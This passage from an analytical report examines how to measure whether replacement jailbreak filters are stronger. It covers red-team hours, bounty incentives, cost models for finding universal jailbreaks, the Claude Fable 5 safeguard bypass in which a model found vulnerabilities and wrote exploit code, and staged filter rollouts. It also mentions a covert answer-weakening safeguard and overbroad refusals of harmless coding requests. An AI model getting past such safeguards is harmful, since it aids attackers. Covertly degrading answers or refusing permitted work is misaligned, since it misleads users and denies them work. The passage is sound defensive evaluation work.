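They give total hours only for the final system. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions, so the upper bound is 1.7 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. The system in the public demonstration had one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, which gives an upper bound of about 1.3. Its upper bound is lower even though somebody broke it, because people attacked it for more than twice as long.

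Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the final system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, while every other system had at least one that took less time. This comparison favors the system with the fewest discoveries, because the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single one, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

### Why hours are not interchangeable

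These calculations assume that every hour of red teaming is equally likely to produce a break, which is wrong, most obviously because testers differ in skill. If an expert needs 20 hours on average to break a filter and a beginner needs 500, 1,000 hours will produce about 50 breaks if experts do the work and two if beginners do. A total number of hours is therefore hard to interpret without a description of who worked them.

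People also learn about a filter as they attack it. The 183 active participants in the prototype's bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each. In the later tests, red-teamers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each universal attack on the old pair, and 100 hours to find the only one on the exchange classifier. If a filter takes 100 hours of study to break, a hundred people who each give up after 26 hours may never break it, but a few who persist could.

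The public demonstration shows that the rate can be far from constant. All four successes came in the last two of the seven days, which would have had a probability of (2/7)^4, or 0.7%, if the rate had been the same throughout the week. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have reported that nobody passed.

Learning may not explain the whole delay, because Anthropic changed the incentives during the week. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who succeeded. A reward attracts more skilled people and gives them a reason to continue, so an hour of work before the announcement may have achieved less than an hour after it.

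A tester's familiarity with the old filter can bias a comparison against either filter. Someone who has spent months attacking the old filter already has techniques that work on it, which makes it look weaker than the new one. But if the new filter is a retrained version with many of the same weaknesses, that experience also helps against it, and a team that attacks the old filter first will break the new one sooner than it otherwise would.

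### Assigning people to filters

The developer recruits one group of red-teamers and divides them between the two filters at random, so that the best ones can't all choose the same filter. Everyone gets the same questions, rewards, feedback and time. Both groups should work in the same weeks so that a technique published halfway through is available to both. If the two products look alike to users, the developer should also not tell people which filter they face, because someone who believes a filter is nearly unbreakable may give up early.

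With small groups, chance can still put two of the three best people on the same filter. A crossover design deals with this by having each person attack both filters in turn, so the developer can compare each person's results on one filter with their results on the other.

If the same red-teamers attack both filters, the order affects the results. Suppose the filters are equally secure, and each red-teamer needs 40 hours to break the first filter but only 30 to break the second, because of the practice. If everyone starts with the old filter, the average times are 40 hours for the old filter and 30 for the new one, so the new filter looks weaker. If a randomly chosen half of the group starts with the old filter and the other half starts with the new one, both averages are 35 hours.

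This correction works only if practice on the old filter helps against the new one as much as practice on the new filter helps against the old one. To check, the developer can compare the filters using only the results from each person's first filter, before any practice on the other. If this comparison disagrees with the full results, it is the safer one, although it uses only half the data. Each person should also get new questions for the second filter, so they can't reuse answers they already have.

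The developer should record how long each break took and the total time spent by each person who never succeeded. Leaving out the people who failed would make a strong filter look weak, because the average would cover only those who broke it. With both records, the developer can draw the same curve as for an automated attack, showing what share of red-teamers had broken each filter after 10, 30 or 100 hours.

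### The cost of finding one jailbreak

Effort can also be measured in money. In a random search of 1,000 fixed attacks, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI spent an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak found against Grok 4.5 and $278 per universal jailbreak found against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A real attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also model someone who tests candidate attacks in random order and stops at the first that works reliably. This attacker puts each candidate through FAR.AI's first screen of eight requests. Candidates that survive face a larger test, for a total of 103 requests, and must work on at least 75% of them. The expected cost is

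price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per confirmed jailbreak × redundancy factor.

The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful candidates are all different and rises if they are near-copies, because the attacker then has to find one particular idea.

With invented numbers, suppose each attempt costs 10 cents and one candidate in ten passes the screen. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average. If one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak, finding one takes an average of 875 attempts and costs about $88. A redundancy factor of 2 would double this to $175.

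In this cost model, a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 costs between $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyberattacks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it costs between $307 and $581. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak against either model. The amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. For example, an attacker who skipped the cheap screen would pay $719 instead of $102 for the chemical weapons jailbreak against Grok.

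When a search finds nothing, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues replace the zero with 3.0, as in the rule of three. With 1,000 candidates, the attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average. The bound is therefore about a third of the cost of testing the whole pool, and searching a larger pool raises it even when the filter stays the same.

Timm and colleagues report the same lower bound, about $14,200, for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which they found nothing. The formula includes each model's price per attempt, so identical bounds suggest a common limit on what the search could show rather than 12 separate measurements.

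Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have this bound in every domain, but they may not be equally secure. A universal jailbreak could cost $15,000 against one and $15 million against the other. Grok 4.5 has the same bound as Fable 5 in biology, although it was cheap to break in every other domain. Similarly, a developer that finds no breaks in its old or new filter can't tell whether they are equally secure. It needs a stronger search that sometimes breaks at least the old one.

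The bound also applies only to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and every dollar spent had the same chance of producing a jailbreak, an attacker would have about a 7% chance of finding one with the first $1,000. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the cost of building it. They also cover only fixed attacks, which tend to stop working against the strongest models before adaptive attacks do.

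### What bounties add

Bounties can reveal problems that a test of the classifier alone would miss. One report on Anthropic's prototype seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a break because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable for a claim about the classifier, but a claim about the product would have to count the error as a break. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure among their lessons, since such bugs can have the same effect as a jailbreak.

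Bounty participants also aim for whatever earns the reward. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful red-teamers had mainly exploited the judge. The answers they elicited contained enough of the expected technical terms to score well, but often lacked the context that would make them useful for causing harm.

The absence of reports is much harder to interpret. Suppose a universal jailbreak exists, 20 people look for it, each with a 5% chance of finding it, and half of those who find it report it. The chance that the company receives no reports is (1 − 0.025)^20, or about 60%, so the lack of reports would be only weak evidence that the filter has no universal jailbreak.

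Whether people look for a break at all depends on the reward. A red-teamer who values their time at $100 an hour and expects to need 100 hours would want at least a two-in-three chance of winning $15,000. For $35,000, a chance of about 29% would be enough. A prize that goes only to the first finder is worth less to each person as more people join. Some people who succeed may prefer to keep the technique, sell it or publish it rather than claim the prize. Anthropic chose the participants in its first bounty partly for their ethical judgement, which was a sensible precaution but makes them less like the attackers the filter has to stop.

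Red-teamers may also stop once they have earned the reward. Sharma and colleagues note that participants were paid for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, and might have found stronger attacks with a better incentive.

A bug bounty can miss jailbreaks that other testers find. In 569,000 queries to the two-stage cascade, nobody in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

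## Evidence from filters in use

After release, a filter faces far more attackers than any bounty can recruit, and some of them will not report what they find. Three days after Claude Fable 5's public release, the US government acted on a report that researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic introduced a new cybersecurity classifier within three weeks and a new biology classifier in August. The two changes show that a developer can learn a lot about a replacement filter from real use but may publish little of what it learns.

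### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "made safe for general use". When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

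That confidence came partly from red teaming. Anthropic reported at launch that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Finding none in 1,000 hours puts an upper bound of three per 1,000 hours on the rate at which attackers find universal jailbreaks. The public can accumulate hours of attacks much faster than a bounty can. If a product has 200 million users and one in 100,000 spends an hour attacking it, they spend 2,000 hours in total.

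Anthropic soon dropped the hidden safeguard that weakened Fable 5's answers about frontier AI development, which the company had estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Flagged requests would instead fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the change on 10 June, after researchers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* places the announcement late that evening, and the company's post, quoted by WinBuzzer, is dated 11 June.

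*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its visible safeguards refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

### The suspension and the dispute over it

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the same date and calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and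 written code showing how to exploit one.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argues that recalling products over a single narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring, for which it keeps customer data for 30 days. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says this should happen through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

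According to Anthropic, the government's letter contained no details of its concern, but the company's own account of its models can support the order. It says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and that safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. An official could reasonably want those safeguards to hold against everyone. If no developer can meet that standard, the standard may be wrong, but it may also be too early to sell such models to the public.

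Anthropic's better argument is that this particular bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reports that all eight other models it tested, including one of its own small models, Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The technology site Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but acknowledged how little outsiders knew. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and others might get more help from the technique than this one group of researchers did.

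Officials also couldn't verify that a filter is impossible to circumvent, because no finite test can rule out a small attack success rate. They could instead require a stated limit on the success rate of attackers with stated resources, and a deadline for fixing whatever gets through. The government lifted the controls on 30 June even though Anthropic did not claim that its new classifier blocked the reported technique every time.

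### "In over 99% of cases"

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and said the classifier blocks the specific technique "in over 99% of cases".

This is some evidence that the technique no longer works reliably. How strong the evidence is depends on how many attempts Anthropic made and how much they varied, and the announcement gives neither. To be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%, the company would have needed at least 299 independent attempts if all of them failed, or 473 if one succeeded.

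A success rate below 1% can also matter to an attacker who can retry. Anthropic says the model may provide some information when an attack succeeds, but not enough detail to help the attacker. If that is right, retrying gains little, but Anthropic published no test of this claim.

The 99% figure covers only one technique, which may be one of several in its attack category. Even if the classifier blocks that technique almost every time, it could be no better than its predecessor against attacks that exploit other weaknesses. It could even be worse against some of them, since retraining can change how a classifier handles inputs that the developer did not mean to affect.

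Anthropic also gives no rate for the old classifier on the same attempts. That rate was presumably much worse, because the technique had worked. But this comparison covers only half of the four-cell design, the attacks developed against the old classifier, and a replacement trained on the attack should do well there. It leaves out attacks developed against the new classifier.

Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both sets of safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment is useful because it comes from outside the company, but praise for both sets doesn't show which is stronger, and Anthropic published no figures from the tests.

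The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Some of the added security may therefore come from blocking more requests of every kind. That could also improve protection against other attack techniques. But Anthropic plans to reduce these false refusals, and the 99% figure might not hold afterwards, so the company would have to repeat the test after each change.

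Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks could make later comparisons more informative. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. A developer that counts all successful jailbreaks equally could choose a filter that lets through one universal jailbreak over a filter that lets through three trivial ones.

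### The August change to the biology filter

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. On 7 August it introduced a narrower classifier, after rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, producing new training data and retraining it.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement doesn't give a miss rate for either classifier or the number of test requests. It says classifiers have to withstand jailbreaks but reports no results from jailbreaks or red teaming, so it leaves open whether the new classifier triggers when an attacker disguises such content.

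The 85% fall in biology fallbacks is no evidence about how well the new classifier catches attacks either. Suppose the old classifier flagged 100,000 requests, ten of them attacks, and the new one flags 15,000 of the same requests. The reduction is 85% whether those 15,000 include all ten attacks or none.

Anthropic's own account of its safeguards gives a reason to want more evidence. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then unlock only requests inside this margin, where the answers do little harm. The August change removed part of the margin by moving the boundary closer to harmful content. An attack that only slightly shifts the classifier's output is now more likely to get a dangerous answer, unless retraining has made the boundary more accurate. Anthropic says the classifier now better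 distinguishes harmless from dual-use requests, which may well be true, but outsiders can't check how far this makes up for the smaller margin.

### Running both filters on live traffic

A developer replacing a filter can run both the old and new filters on every request for a while before switching. The product blocks a request if either filter flags it, and people judge the requests on which the filters disagree.

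Safety engineers use similar arrangements. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider an old safety system with an added monitor that can trigger the safety action by itself. The combination fails only when both parts fail, so its failures are a subset of the old system's. Similarly, adding a new filter to the old one should not let more attacks through, even if the new filter is useless. Salako and colleagues allow for rare exceptions in which adding a safety element makes the system less safe. A programming error in the connection between two filters could cause such an exception.

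As with other layers, the developer can't simply multiply the two miss rates, because that assumes the failures are independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call this assumption unrealistic for parallel systems.

During the trial, the developer pays for both filters and users get false refusals from both. To avoid the extra refusals, the developer can run the new filter silently at first, recording what it would have blocked while only the old filter blocks anything.

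Suppose the trial covers ten million requests, of which 100 are attacks. The old filter flags 10,000 requests that the new one doesn't, and the new filter flags 5,000 that the old one doesn't. The 10,000 matter more, because the new filter would let through any attack among them. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of these and find no attack, the upper bound on the attack rate is 0.3%. That still allows about 30 attacks in the 10,000, almost a third of all the attacks. Reading all 10,000 would take 500 hours at three minutes each, a small expense for a large company.

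Attacks that both filters miss do not show up as disagreements, so the developer can't calculate either filter's miss rate from the trial. The developer also learns little about attackers who adapt to the new filter, because the old one is still in place to stop them.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the developer then switches to the new filter and handles another ten million requests without learning of a successful attack. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, these include about 100 attacks. If the filter misses none of 100 independent attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on its miss rate. The ten million requests therefore provide no more evidence of security than 100 blocked attacks in a test. A bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 attacks, or 300 million requests.

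Even the 3% bound holds only if the developer would notice every miss. If it notices a share v of them, the bound becomes 3% / v. A developer that notices one miss in ten can rule out only miss rates above 30%, and one that notices fewer than three in 100 can't rule out any miss rate.

The developer can't estimate v from the record alone, but it can have red-teamers attack the live product in ways they know work, without warning the people who monitor it. The share of these attacks that the monitors find is an estimate of v, though probably too high if criminals hide their attacks more carefully.

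Many successful attacks go unreported. The bypass of Fable 5 became known because researchers found it and wrote a report. A criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and the victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell whether an AI model helped. Anthropic has since opened a program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, but these measures only help with jailbreaks that people want to report.

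Field data on attacks also arrive late, because attackers need time to move on from methods they developed against the old filter. Complaints about false refusals come much sooner, since users usually notice them at once and have a reason to complain. A developer can therefore learn within days that a filter is too strict, but may take months to learn that it is too weak.

A filter may change again before there is enough evidence from use to compare it with the old one. Fable 5's first cybersecurity classifier was in public use for only three days before the suspension, far too short a time to compare it meaningfully with its successor. The first biology classifier was in use for about 40 days before Anthropic narrowed it.

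### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers who replace a nuclear plant's safety system also believe the new system is better and see very few failures. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far such a belief and a failure-free record can support the replacement. It measures reliability as the probability that a system fails on a random demand, such as a signal to shut down the reactor. For a filter, a demand is an attack and a failure is a missed attack.

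Their method starts with two beliefs. The assessor has confidence 1 − α that the old system's failure probability is at most p_A, and confidence c that the new system is no worse than the old. Many prior distributions fit these beliefs. The assessor uses whichever makes the new system look worst. Before any tests, and if c is greater than α, its expected failure probability could be as high as

1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A).

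In the paper's example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The table shows the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Before testing | After 10 demands, no failure | After 1,000 demands, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 0.51% | 0.104% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% |
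| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.100% |

Ten successes improve the result greatly because the worst case before testing allows for a new system that always fails, and a single success rules that out. With these beliefs, however, even an endless record without failures can't bring the expected probability of failure below 0.1%, because the new system may be only as good as the old one, and the assessor has not claimed that the old one fails less often than 1 time in 1,000.

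The hypothetical team also had ten successes, but most of the support in the first row comes from the beliefs. To be 99% confident that the old filter misses at most 1 attack in 1,000, the team would need to have seen it block about 4,600 independent attacks without a miss. And 90% confidence that the new filter is no worse is most of what the team was trying to establish. The average also hides a serious risk, because in the worst case there is still a 4% chance after ten successes that the new filter misses almost one attack in ten.

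Littlewood and colleagues warn against using the old system's record as the prior for the new one. This is too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse, because it ignores the possibility that an improvement turns a system that would have failed the test into one just good enough to pass. With one of the paper's priors and 100,000 failure-free demands, this approach gives an expected failure probability of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000.

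A developer needs evidence to justify its confidence that a replacement filter is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has quantified this confidence, and they chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made systems less reliable. If a developer had thoroughly retested its last 20 filter replacements and found that none was worse than the filter it replaced, the rule for zero events would give an upper bound of 14% on the chance that the next one is worse, or at least 86% confidence that it is not. Few developers are likely to have such a record, and it would apply only to similar replacements.

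In the 2021 paper, a longer failure-free record for the old system at first reduces the number of tests the new one needs, but eventually increases it without limit. The better the old system proves to be, the harder it is for the new one to match it, and the stated beliefs don't rule out a poor replacement for an excellent system.

These calculations assume that demands are independent and come from the same source before and after the change. Attacks on a filter, unlike temperature rises in a reactor, are aimed at whatever the safeguard handles worst, and attackers repeat the ones that work. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in a conservative bound. A developer would still have to judge how quickly attackers will adapt.

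The same difficulty arises when a developer moves a proven filter to a new setting. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance component from Ariane 4. Engineers wrongly believed the new rocket would place no greater demands on the component. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* reports that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to those of Fable 5. Experience with one model is useful evidence about the other, but the company still has to test the classifiers on both.

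### Releasing a new filter in stages

A developer that can't be sure about a replacement can limit the damage if it turns out to be worse. It can switch in stages and move on only after checking the results of each:

1. Run both filters on stored requests, which affects no users.
2. Run the new filter silently on live traffic while the old one makes the decisions.
3. Block a request if either filter objects, and have people judge the disagreements.
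4. Let the new filter decide alone for a small share of accounts.
5. Extend it to everyone, and keep the old filter ready to return.

In the fourth stage, the developer should assign each account, rather than each request, to one filter. Otherwise an attacker could send the same request repeatedly until it reached the weaker filter. Attackers can still open several accounts, so the developer should watch for the same attack repeated across accounts.

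A small stage reveals technical faults and sudden increases in false refusals, but very little about security. One percent of ten million requests is 100,000, and at the attack rate in the earlier example, about one of those would be an attack. The developer therefore needs red-teamers to attack the new filter during this stage too.

Starting with trusted customers has a similar limit. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners first, which reduces the risk of misuse. But such customers are the least likely to attack a filter, so months without an incident among them are weak evidence of how the filter will perform when the public uses it.

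In biology, Anthropic began with a filter that was much too broad and narrowed it later, so early mistakes mostly inconvenienced users. That safety margin disappears as the filter narrows, and each narrower version needs the same evidence as any other replacement. The August announcement gives no conditions under which the company would restore the broader filter.

Before the switch, a developer should set the conditions for returning to the old filter. For example, it could return after one confirmed universal jailbreak, or after three harmful answers that the old filter would have blocked. It should also decide who can order the return and practise carrying it out. The old filter has to keep working with the current model, so if it is a probe, it must be retrained when the model changes.

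Restoring the old filter does not undo the harm already done, so how quickly the developer notices a problem matters as much as how quickly it can switch back. If a new filter lets through 20 more harmful answers a day than the old one, switching back after two days limits the extra answers to 40, while switching back after a month allows 600. Restoring the old filter also helps only if that filter blocks the attack in question. The June 2026 bypass beat Fable 5's first public filter, so Anthropic had no earlier one to restore and had to train a new one.
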